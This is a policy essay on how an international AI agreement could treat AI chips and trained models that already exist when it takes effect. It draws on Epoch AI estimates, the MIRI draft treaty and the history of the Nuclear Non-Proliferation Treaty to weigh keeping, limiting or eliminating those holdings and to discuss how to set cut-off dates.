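# Existing AI chips and already-trained models at the start of an international AI agreement

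## What chips and models exist when an agreement takes effect

Proposals for an international agreement on advanced AI mostly work by limiting computing power, because developers need thousands of specialised chips to build the largest AI systems and inspectors can find chips more easily than ideas. No such agreement exists. If states concluded one, there would already be AI chips with the combined power of tens of millions of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and a large number of finished AI models, some of which anyone can download. Deciding what to do about these existing chips and models is a separate task from writing rules for future ones.

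### Chips, training runs and weights

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor that does many simple calculations at the same time. The *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, a forecasting project, explains that these chips are far better than ordinary processors at AI arithmetic because most of it can be split into parallel pieces. Any rule on AI chips has to define which processors it covers. AI 2027 sets its threshold just below Nvidia's leading chip of 2021, so chips at least roughly a quarter as efficient as an H100 qualify as AI chips.

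Because chips differ so much in computing power, analysts count them in H100-equivalents. One H100 does about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Most public figures come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, which divides each chip type's peak speed by the H100's. In an example from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI compares 8-bit speeds and says the choice of bit size rarely changes the ratio. The unit is based on peak speed, and real performance can differ.

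In a training run, a developer uses large amounts of text and other data to repeatedly adjust a model's internal numbers, called weights, so that its predictions improve. A large model has hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. The size of a run is measured by its total number of arithmetic steps, in floating-point operations (FLOP). When the run ends, the weights sit in files, and anyone with the files and enough chips can run the model. A developer can also train the model further, which is called post-training, to make it follow instructions or reason at greater length. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, made its R1 model by post-training a model whose main training run it had already finished.

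An agreement that covered only new chips and new training runs would leave every data centre with the chips it had when the agreement entered into force, and those chips could carry out a forbidden run as well as new ones could. Finished models would stay in use, and developers might keep post-training them in steps too small for a limit on large runs to catch. To cover existing chips and models, drafters have to set a cut-off date, which may differ from the date of entry into force. Existing chips are those manufactured by the cut-off date, whether installed, stored, in transit or broken. Existing models are those whose training had finished by then, whether or not they had been released.

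*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains the most detailed text on existing holdings. The paper, from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, sets out a full example agreement, referred to here as the MIRI draft. States that joined would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and would approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. They would also locate existing chips and allow no cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. People would keep access to current AI applications that count as safe.

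The MIRI draft's ceiling is 10^24 FLOP. One H100 at full speed would need about 32 years to do that many operations and 16 would need two years, but a site with 100,000 would need less than three hours. That site could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the ceiling, in 12 days. Real runs are slower, and Scher and colleagues assume half the peak rate in their cost estimates, but doubling these times changes little. A state that hid one large data centre would have enough hardware to break the limit.

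### The world's AI chips

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to roughly 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If chips take one quarter to go from delivery to operation, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running, and if they take two quarters, about 12 million. The remaining four to eight million would have been sold but not yet running. They count as existing chips under the definition above, but a survey of working data centres would miss them.

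The stock is also very young. It tripled during 2025, so about two-thirds of it by computing power was less than a year old when the year ended. Growth has since slowed a little. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page gives a rise of 2.6 times in a year as of November 2026, and the capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, against about six times in 2023. If that pace continued to the end of 2026, cumulative sales would be somewhere above 50 million H100-equivalents, though this is an extrapolation, not a count. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s, or a tenth of what the whole industry had sold by the end of 2025. Moving an agreement's cut-off date by three months would therefore shift several million H100-equivalents from one side of it to the other.

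The capacity to run existing models is probably growing faster than raw operations per second. Epoch AI now publishes a second index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. By that index, the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) grew 4.6 times over the same year.

All of these figures are estimates based on company accounts, analysts and press reports. Epoch AI gives most of its sales figures a 90% confidence interval that spans a factor of about two. It tracks five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and leaves out the smaller ones. It does not subtract retired chips, and its headline figures omit chipmakers' unsold stock. A government with access to sales records could make better estimates, but the public figures that outsiders might use to check a state's own list are off by an unknown number of millions of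 chips.

The American share of this stock can be measured by location or by ownership, and the two figures are nearly the same. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reports, based on customs records, that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. By ownership, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The two shares need not move together, because American companies build data centres abroad and Chinese customers rent chips located outside China. Since treaty duties fall on states, a drafter has to say whether a chip in a Gulf data centre with an American owner and an Asian tenant belongs on one state's list or on several.

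China's share is the least certain of the large ones. The newsletter chipbriefing, in *Visualising the AI buildout + Personal News*, cites an estimate that Chinese companies held about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly five times as many as at the beginning of 2024. That would be 6% of world sales, and it leaves out smuggled chips, for which Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000. Domestic production will not change China's share much soon, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

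The table separates chip ownership from chip use because the companies that train the best-known models mostly rent their chips. All figures are for the end of 2025.

| Holder | H100-equivalents | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| World | about 20 million | chips sold |
| World | 12 to 16 million | chips running, depending on the installation delay |
| Google | about 5 million | chips owned |
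| Meta | about 2.3 million | chips owned |
| Chinese companies | about 1.16 million | chips owned, without smuggled ones |
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million | chips used, nearly all rented |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | chips used, nearly all rented |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | chips used, mostly owned |

The rows overlap, since Google's five million chips include some that it rents to Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power (these three plus the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta) used less than half of the world's running chips. The rest probably ran smaller developers' models, open-weight models, image and speech systems, and the software that chooses posts and ads for social media feeds. So most existing chips were doing work that an agreement against the most advanced AI would not need to stop, but the same chips could be switched to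 work that it would need to stop.

Three sites held 7 to 9% of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, held about 500,000 H100-equivalents, and xAI's two Colossus data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, held about 550,000 between them. New Carlisle later reached about 700,000, with 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Colossus 2 has since overtaken it, and its owner (now SpaceX, which absorbed xAI) is aiming for about 1.4 million. Outsiders know of no site in China on this scale. Epoch AI puts Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of Colossus 2.

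It is harder to say how much of the stock is in sites like these. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes leading systems of more than 100,000 chips, but its dataset covers only 10 to 20% of world capacity. Epoch AI's newer tracker, built on satellite images and permits, also covers a minority of the stock. A few dozen very large campuses would probably be easy to list on the first day, but well over half of the chips are probably in places no public source has mapped.

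### The models already trained

The number of existing models is less well known than the number of chips. Epoch AI keeps a database of more than 3,200 machine-learning systems going back to 1950, most of them far too small to matter here. The largest training run Epoch knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP. The computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, they would have passed the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP almost four years before Grok 4, so practically every leading model of recent years exceeds it.

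The only available count is of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. Longterm Wiki, a secondary compilation and not a strong source, reports more than 30 such models by mid-2025. The number above 10^24 FLOP must be higher, since it also includes many smaller models. At least one model, Grok 4, is above 10^26 FLOP, and almost certainly several are by now. Any count from public data would be a minimum, because Epoch AI has little information on the training of closed models after early 2025, and no public list includes models that companies have trained but never released.

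There is also no firm figure for open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights for anyone to download. Some exceed the MIRI draft's ceiling. Scher and colleagues name two open-weight models just above it, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4×10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5×10^24. So when an agreement with that ceiling took effect, copies of models above it would already be on private computers in many countries, and no government could list them all.

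Training compute also becomes a less reliable guide to a model's capabilities over time. Better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months, according to an estimate reproduced by Longterm Wiki. At that rate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP in 2026 could match one trained with about eight times as much in 2024. A rule that sorted existing models by FLOP alone would therefore treat some older, weaker models more strictly than newer, stronger ones.

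Chips and weights call for different treatment, in large part because they differ physically. A chip is an object with a maker and a buyer. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a building with hundreds of thousands of them needs a power supply that shows up in permits and satellite images. Chips also fail and go out of date, typically within perhaps three to six years, so a stock shrinks unless someone replenishes it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte per weight, fills one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Copying it costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place, so an inspector who watches a company delete a file learns little about how many copies remain. Weights also don't wear out. Those from 2025 will work just as well in 2045, and by then people may have found better ways to use them.

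Running a model requires chips, however, and serving a large model to many users at once requires a fair number of them. Control over chips therefore gives some control over models, including those whose weights have leaked or been published. This control is weaker for smaller models, and there is almost none over a model that can run on a few chips of the kind that the MIRI draft would let people keep.

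### Where diplomacy stands

No international agreement limits how many AI chips a state may hold or how large a model it may train. The nearest thing is the dialogue on AI that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, the two countries held their first AI dialogue within their regular economic and trade consultations at that month's trade talks. Days later, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the next round was set for November. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Donald Trump's preferred name for the technology.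 Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

The results of the November round are unclear. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that the dialogue was under way and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. On 19 November Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI,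 according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims a broader agreement, as its title suggests, but it is a weak source and the claim is uncorroborated. Neither government appears to have published the outcome of a separate dialogue round by late November.

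These reports don't cover how many chips a country holds or the models it has trained. The US and Chinese governments increasingly disagreed about chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The dispute over chips and export controls was still unresolved after the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The two presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

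## Choosing whether existing holdings are kept, limited or eliminated

Negotiators have to settle what a state may do with the chips and models it already has before they can negotiate inspections or dates. The state could keep them under the old terms, keep them under certain conditions, or give them up along with every other state. States have tried all three approaches with weapons, and the results differ greatly for the leading state, the runner-up and the state that has none.

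### What each rule requires

Under a keeping rule, a state may go on holding and using what it has on the cut-off date, without reporting it or letting inspectors in. Drafters can apply the rule to every state, so that each keeps its own stock and none may add to it (a freeze), or to a named group, whose members keep their holdings while all other states promise never to acquire any. A freeze on AI chips would leave the United States with about 72% of the world's AI computing power and China with about 10%. This would suit the United States best. China could no longer catch up, though it would also stop falling further behind, and a state with no chips would have to rent them from states that have them.

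A limiting rule lets a holder keep what it has declared, in places that inspectors can visit, for uses that the agreement permits, and up to any ceiling the agreement sets. An undeclared chip then violates the agreement wherever it is, as does a declared chip used for a forbidden purpose. Lawyers use "grandfathering" to mean letting older things continue, with or without such conditions.

An agreement can set different ceilings for different countries. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted three tons of battleship for every five that Britain and the United States each kept, and the parties scrapped dozens of ships, which the treaty listed by name. Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the treaty lapsed two years later. The MIRI draft sets the same training ceiling for all countries and does not limit how many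 monitored chips each may own, although its governing council could cap yearly production. The leading country would keep its chips and the income from them but could not use them for the largest training runs. A country with no chips could still buy them if it accepted inspectors.

Under elimination, every state, including the largest holder, destroys or disables its stock by a deadline or hands it to an international body, and nobody makes more. The largest holder loses most. The runner-up loses less and ends up level with it. A state with no stock of its own loses the services it was renting. At the 2025 price of $500,000 for 16 H100s, the chips sold by the end of that year would cost about $600 billion to replace. This estimate is probably too high, because newer chips cost less for the same computing power.

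States with very unequal holdings also find it hard to agree on who goes first. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered through its envoy Bernard Baruch to give them up once an international authority controlled dangerous nuclear work everywhere. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The two sides did not agree, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Large holders of chemical weapons later destroyed their stocks under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but their armies had already largely stopped relying on those weapons.

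If existing chips were eliminated, chipmakers could replace the whole 2025 stock in about eight months at the 2026 pace of sales, roughly 30 million H100-equivalents a year. An agreement that eliminates existing chips would therefore also have to close the chip factories or monitor them permanently.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a case of keeping

The best-known rule that lets some parties keep what they already hold is in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other party joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

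Article I forbids the five nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, or to help a non-nuclear-weapon state make them. In Article II the other states promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire such weapons. Article III requires these other states to accept safeguards (accounting checks and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA) on all nuclear material in their peaceful programmes. It also forbids any party to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply. The five have no matching duty to open their own programmes, and these articles don't limit how many warheads they may hold or stop them from building better ones.

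In exchange, the other states got two things. Article IV confirms their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits the parties to share it, so a state that gave up the bomb could still have reactors, medical isotopes and foreign help. Article VI obliges all parties "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline or numerical target. The preamble includes the goal of eliminating nuclear weapons from national arsenals, but leaves this to a later treaty, "pursuant to a Treaty on general and complete disarmament" (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). *Understanding the text of the treaty*, an annotated edition from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit, describes the preamble's disarmament goal as vague and without a clear timeline, and notes that international tension has to ease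 before disarmament can happen.

### What became of the bargain

The NPT has done better at stopping the spread of nuclear weapons than at reducing them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them now. Scher and colleagues note that the NPT generally gets credit for keeping the number down. That is fair, but American alliances probably helped too, since countries such as Germany and Japan were protected by a nuclear-armed ally.

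India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India tested nuclear devices in 1974 and 1998, Pakistan tested its own within weeks of India's 1998 tests, and Israel has never confirmed its arsenal. Because the treaty recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, India could join only by first giving up its weapons. In 2008 the countries that control nuclear exports nevertheless agreed to let India buy civilian nuclear technology, which the treaty had offered as the reward for renouncing nuclear weapons.

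The non-nuclear-weapon states had real leverage only once, when the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had to decide, 25 years after it took effect, whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period. In April 1995 the Security Council adopted a resolution with security assurances for these states. A month later the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, as part of a package that included principles for disarmament, a stronger review process and a resolution on the Middle East. After that, the non-nuclear-weapon states could no longer threaten to let the treaty expire. They still won more promises at the 2000 review conference, a meeting of all parties held every five years, which agreed on 13 practical steps toward disarmament, largely on the initiative of a group of countries that included Brazil, Egypt, Ireland and South Africa.

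Since then the five have done little of what they promised in 2000. The world's stock of warheads did fall, from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to 12,241 in January 2025. The United States and Russia made most of the cuts under treaties with each other, the last of which, New START, expired in February 2026 with no successor. The two countries hold 90% of the January 2025 total, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

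The most recent NPT review conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. The immediate cause was a dispute between the United States and Iran. According to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), American delegates insisted on wording that faulted Iran, and Iran refused it and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites. Russia blocked agreement in 2022 over a Ukrainian power plant that its troops occupied, and the United States blocked it in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East.

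The conference text had already been weakened on disarmament before the Iran dispute prevented its adoption. The conference's president circulated four drafts. The last dropped the principle that the treaty's indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons, along with criticism of states that enlarge or modernise their arsenals, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) argues that the five nuclear powers' resistance to serious disarmament talks also contributed to the failure. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association in Washington, found in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026) that states still voice strong support for the treaty but follow through weakly.

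In 2017, 122 non-nuclear-weapon states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which requires elimination. A state with warheads can join, but it must take them out of service at once and destroy them on a fixed schedule. The treaty entered into force in January 2021. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, so it has so far placed new legal limits only on states that had no nuclear weapons to give up.

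### The charge of discrimination

Critics have said since the 1960s that the NPT divides the world into nuclear haves and have-nots and makes the division permanent. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, called it "nuclear apartheid". Critics object that the line between the groups depends on who tested early rather than who can be trusted. They also object that the non-nuclear-weapon states' duties took effect at once and are checked by inspectors, while the duty to disarm has no deadline and no one to enforce it.

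Defenders of the treaty have decent answers to the complaint about the line between the five recognised nuclear-weapon states and everyone else. A non-nuclear-weapon state is safer when its neighbours also stay non-nuclear, whatever the five do. In the 1960s the realistic alternative to five recognised holders was probably a dozen or more holders, since neither the American nor the Soviet government was about to disarm. Defenders have a much weaker answer on the promise to disarm, after three failed conferences. According to the United Nations, its disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told reporters after the 2026 conference that nuclear-weapon states were wrong to assume others would keep their side of the deal without disarmament. Yet most non-nuclear-weapon states have stayed, because they have no better deal available and the treaty still protects them from each other.

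For an AI agreement, this suggests that unequal terms can last for decades if the weaker parties also benefit from them. It also suggests that an undated promise to reduce the inequality later is likely to go unmet, so if the leading states agree to cut their holdings, the agreement has to include the schedule.

### Joining late and leaving

South Africa is the only country that built nuclear weapons itself and then gave them all up. It took apart six finished bombs and joined the NPT in 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state. IAEA inspectors then checked its account of what it had made.

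The breakup of the Soviet Union in 1991 left nuclear warheads in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range warheads, the third-largest number of any country, although Moscow kept the means to launch them. All three countries joined the NPT as non-nuclear-weapon states in 1993 and 1994 and had sent the warheads to Russia by the end of 1996. Ukraine received fuel for its power reactors, American money for dismantling, and a memorandum in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Any government asked to hand over its chips under an AI agreement will know this history and want a firmer guarantee than a memorandum.

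China and France did not join the NPT until 1992, and they kept their arsenals because they were among the five states the treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states. Whether a state that joins late can keep its weapons therefore depends on its test record.

The MIRI draft has no article on joining late. It gives parties 120 days from entry into force to declare every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and move it into monitored sites, but it sets no separate deadline for a state that joins in, say, the fifth year. Presumably a late joiner would declare its chips and keep them, as the founders did. If so, a state could stay outside, build up a stock without inspections and join later on the same terms. Scher and colleagues would limit this by denying outsiders chips and chipmaking equipment, which works only if the export controls are effective. The agreement could also let late joiners keep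 no more than they held on the cut-off date.

The NPT lets a member withdraw on three months' notice and does not require it to return anything it acquired as a member. North Korea is the only state to have left. It joined in 1985, accepted IAEA inspections in 1992, and gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, citing American and South Korean military exercises and an IAEA demand to inspect two suspect sites. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2011) recounts that North Korea suspended the notice on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and claimed that the one remaining day was enough. It tested its first nuclear device in 2006. The Security Council then imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept its weapons, and by one 2025 estimate it has about 60 warheads.

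The MIRI draft is much stricter about withdrawal. A state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, either move all its larger chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment abroad, to a place the agreement's council approves, or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues say this goes beyond what they readily found in past withdrawal clauses. If the state later works toward superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental tasks, the remaining parties may act against it, with sabotage or military force as a last resort.

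The rule would be hardest to apply to the states that matter most, the United States and China. They are the council's first two members, and it decides by consensus. If the United States gave notice of withdrawal, it would remain a member for a year, and nothing in the draft excludes it from the vote on where its chips may go, so it could block the decision. The website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies has another version, in which an international agency supervises the handover. That avoids the veto, but removing 70% of the world's chips from an unwilling country would be no easier.

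Scher and colleagues accept that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear weapons programme, and they list stronger measures that a treaty could add. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's clusters. Chips could have locks that need regular approval from several countries. States could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew. Each measure would work without the withdrawing state's cooperation, but would also give a rival leverage over a country's economy from the first day. The locks and switches do not yet exist in a form that states could trust.

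### Would a freeze lock in the American lead?

A freeze on AI chips would preserve the American lead over China, about seven to one, for as long as the chips lasted. Warheads can stay in service for decades with maintenance, but AI chips last only a few years. A freeze that allowed no replacement would therefore gradually eliminate the existing chips, while one that allowed like-for-like replacement would keep the ratio indefinitely. Because the replacement rule would determine whether the American advantage lasts, China would have good reason to fight over it.

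The gap matters less for permitted work than for breakout. A large Chinese site could reach the MIRI draft's training ceiling within hours, so extra American chips would give no advantage in permitted training, but they would if the agreement collapsed. Consider a training run of 10^27 FLOP, twice the size of the largest known one, with chips running at half of peak speed. A site with 500,000 H100-equivalents, about the size of Amazon's Indiana campus at the end of 2025, would need around 46 days, while a site with 100,000 would need more than seven months. The United States would start any race from a better position, and both governments would know this while the agreement was still in force.

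Models could be a longer-lasting source of inequality. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone. Under a joint pause that let existing models keep running, that gap might never close. By their count, 50 to 100 models were above the 10^24 ceiling in mid-2025, and more exist now. Their owners could keep selling access, while a country without such a model could not lawfully train its own. Open-weight models reduce this advantage, but the best closed models would stay with the companies that made them.

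China has both rejected and accepted terms like these. It refused for two decades to join the NPT, which it criticised as serving the superpowers, then joined in 1992 as one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. It has declined to join American and Russian talks on limiting nuclear arms, arguing that the countries with the largest arsenals should cut first. Beijing could make the same argument about chips, and ask for American cuts or for room to grow. It could add that the United States has restricted its access to chips for years and would now be proposing to make the resulting gap permanent.

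However, the MIRI draft offers China several things that American export controls do not. The training ceiling would be the same for China and the United States. China would have a veto over the council's decisions, and its inspectors would have to approve in writing every training run above 10^22 FLOP, including those in American data centres. Chip sales between members would have a presumption of approval. Scher and colleagues list ceding the American technological lead among the agreement's drawbacks. Chinese officials may also prefer a freeze to the present trend, in which American companies' share of the world's chips has been rising. But if they expect domestic chipmaking to close the gap within a few years, they would do better to wait.

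The resentment might come from the fact that only the United States and China have a permanent say. They can change the thresholds, approve or block training runs in every other country, and amend the agreement without a vote of the other parties. Scher and colleagues point out that their draft, unlike the NPT, aims to stop something that nobody has built yet, so no state would lawfully own a superintelligence while others went without. That answers much of the discrimination charge on paper, but India or France would find an equal ceiling easier to accept than letting two rivals decide when to change it.

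### Why drafters expect states to accept

The MIRI draft's case depends on fear of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to sign, and they expect governments to accept an agreement only once leaders believe that any country's superintelligence would threaten them all. They expect most governments to conclude then that they would be worse off outside the agreement.

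Members could keep using their chips, under monitoring, to run existing models such as the current version of ChatGPT, and could keep buying chips. In a post on how the agreement would handle states that stay out, MIRI also proposes access to members' computing clusters for socially useful work, and technical help and cost-sharing for poorer countries. Founding members would pay for most of the early monitoring, which would make it cheaper to join later. Article IV of the NPT offers much the same trade for nuclear reactors.

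Countries outside the agreement would lose access to new AI chips and the machines that make them, and would face sanctions, import bans on their AI services and the risk of sabotage. MIRI expects their existing chips to break down or go out of date, so that the unmonitored stock shrinks without anyone seizing it. That seems right for a country that depends on imports, since one Taiwanese company makes about 90% of the most advanced processors and one Dutch company makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. It would not hold for a country with its own chip factories, and China has the beginnings of such an industry. The incentives could therefore bring in almost every other country, but only if the United States and China had already agreed.

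The trade is different for the United States and China, because they already control most of the benefits. The United States can run its own data centres without anyone's permission, so an offer of access to chips is worth little to it. It would be giving up its lead in return for an assurance that China had stopped too. Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of human extinction should be reason enough to do this. An American president who thought the risk was far lower would see the country giving up a lot for little in return, and the design of the incentives does not change that.

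Such incentives also had limits under the NPT. The threat of sanctions did not stop North Korea, and India obtained civilian nuclear trade without joining. An AI coalition that sold chips to a friendly country outside it would weaken its best argument for membership.

### Other published proposals

Most other plans focus on future training runs or new chips and say little about existing chips and models. Scher and colleagues observe that some plans omit the task of finding existing chips, while others implicitly depend on it, for instance when they call for adding new security features to chips already in use.

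Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes hard caps of 10^27 FLOP on training a model and 10^20 operations per second on running one. Every model with a published compute estimate, including Grok 4, would be legal under the training cap, so the cap would in effect allow existing models to be kept. The running cap equals the capacity of about 100,000 H100s. The largest sites exceed that, but a company could comply by splitting a site's work among several models.

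*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, comes closer to letting states keep their existing chips. It proposes that governments track advanced chips and keep them from terrorists and hostile states. The great powers could hold as many chips as they liked and would deter each other by threatening sabotage. The paper treats states without chips mainly as countries that should not get them.

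A 2023 paper by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis would give one multinational laboratory the sole right to develop advanced AI, with a moratorium everywhere else. Member states would share the benefits, which would help states without chips or models more than most plans do. The paper does not cover the rules needed to enforce the moratorium, and those rules would determine what happens to chips in other data centres. *Building the Pause Button* (2025), by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, combines usage limits built into chips with licences and caps on production. These controls suit chips that have not yet been made. Existing chips would have to be found and refitted.

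The MIRI draft goes furthest on existing holdings, limiting both chips and models. Where monitoring can't show what chips are doing, they must be switched off and inspectors must confirm it, which comes close to elimination. Scher and colleagues considered destroying all chips but rejected it, because they expect that monitoring can work and do not think a longer breakout time clearly justifies losing everything the chips are used for. For governments that are not ready for any of this, they sketch earlier stages, starting with the United States and China exchanging yearly confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems, including where their data centres are.

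### Questions that decide the choice

The choice depends mostly on how much ordinary use a holding has, whether its owner can hide it, how quickly it could be replaced if destroyed, and how quickly a cheater could do harm with it. Civilian value is a reason to limit holdings rather than eliminate them, because destruction wastes that value and makes the leading state less likely to sign. Ease of hiding is a reason against both limits and elimination, since only honest states would comply. How easily chips can be hidden depends on how many are at a site. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and think the search may become quite difficult below 100.

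The main argument for elimination is that it lengthens breakout time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if states dismantled chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. If the chips were left in place, breakout would take weeks or months. They accept the shorter time because they trust inspectors to notice a violation and governments to act on it. A drafter who trusted either less would have to lean toward elimination. The table compares warheads with chips and models on each question.

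| Question | Nuclear warheads | AI chips | Existing models | What it favours for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it have civilian value? | Almost none | High, and the same chip can do permitted or forbidden work | High, for as long as chips are available to run them | Limits on use |
| Can a holder hide it? | Yes, though making the material leaves traces | Hard for large sites, fairly easy for a few dozen chips | Very easy, since the files fit on a portable drive | Limits on large chip sites; little hope of eliminating models |
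| How fast can it come back? | Months to years if the material and expertise remain | Under a year for the world's 2025 stock if factories keep running; a decade or more if they close | At once from a hidden copy | Elimination of chips only if it covers the factories |
| How long is breakout? | Short for a state that keeps its material | Weeks to months with large sites intact | None for using a model; training a better one takes chips | Elimination or disabling of chips if states doubt that they could react in time |

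## Setting the cut-off date and preventing a rush before it

Whether an agreement lets governments keep their existing chips and models or limits them, it needs a cut-off date to define what counts as existing. If governments know that date in advance, and older holdings get easier terms than newer ones, each government has a reason to buy chips and finish training runs before then, and to suspect its rivals of doing the same. Announcing an agreement meant to slow AI development could therefore speed it up for a year or two.

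States will rush harder before the cut-off date if the agreement treats existing chips and models much better than new ones. The MIRI draft treats old and new chips almost the same, since members register both and can keep buying more. A state would rush to acquire chips mainly if it feared a later cap on production or expected the agreement to collapse. For models, the difference is large. Scher and colleagues set the cut-off at the date the agreement enters into force, so a model trained with 10^26 FLOP could stay in use if its developer finished it the day before, but a developer who started the same training run on the date itself would break the agreement.

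The draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would ban the possession and use of any AI system above 10^24 FLOP, with no cut-off date or exception for older models. Nobody would gain by finishing such a model early, since it would become illegal anyway. But the ban would also cover nearly every leading model already in use.

### Four dates

The cut-off date can match any of at least three dates in a treaty's history, or fall before all of them. The first is when governments announce that they are negotiating, or reporters find out. The second is when governments sign the finished text, which usually does not bind them yet. The third is entry into force, when enough states have ratified the treaty (formally accepted it, often after a vote in parliament) for it to take effect.

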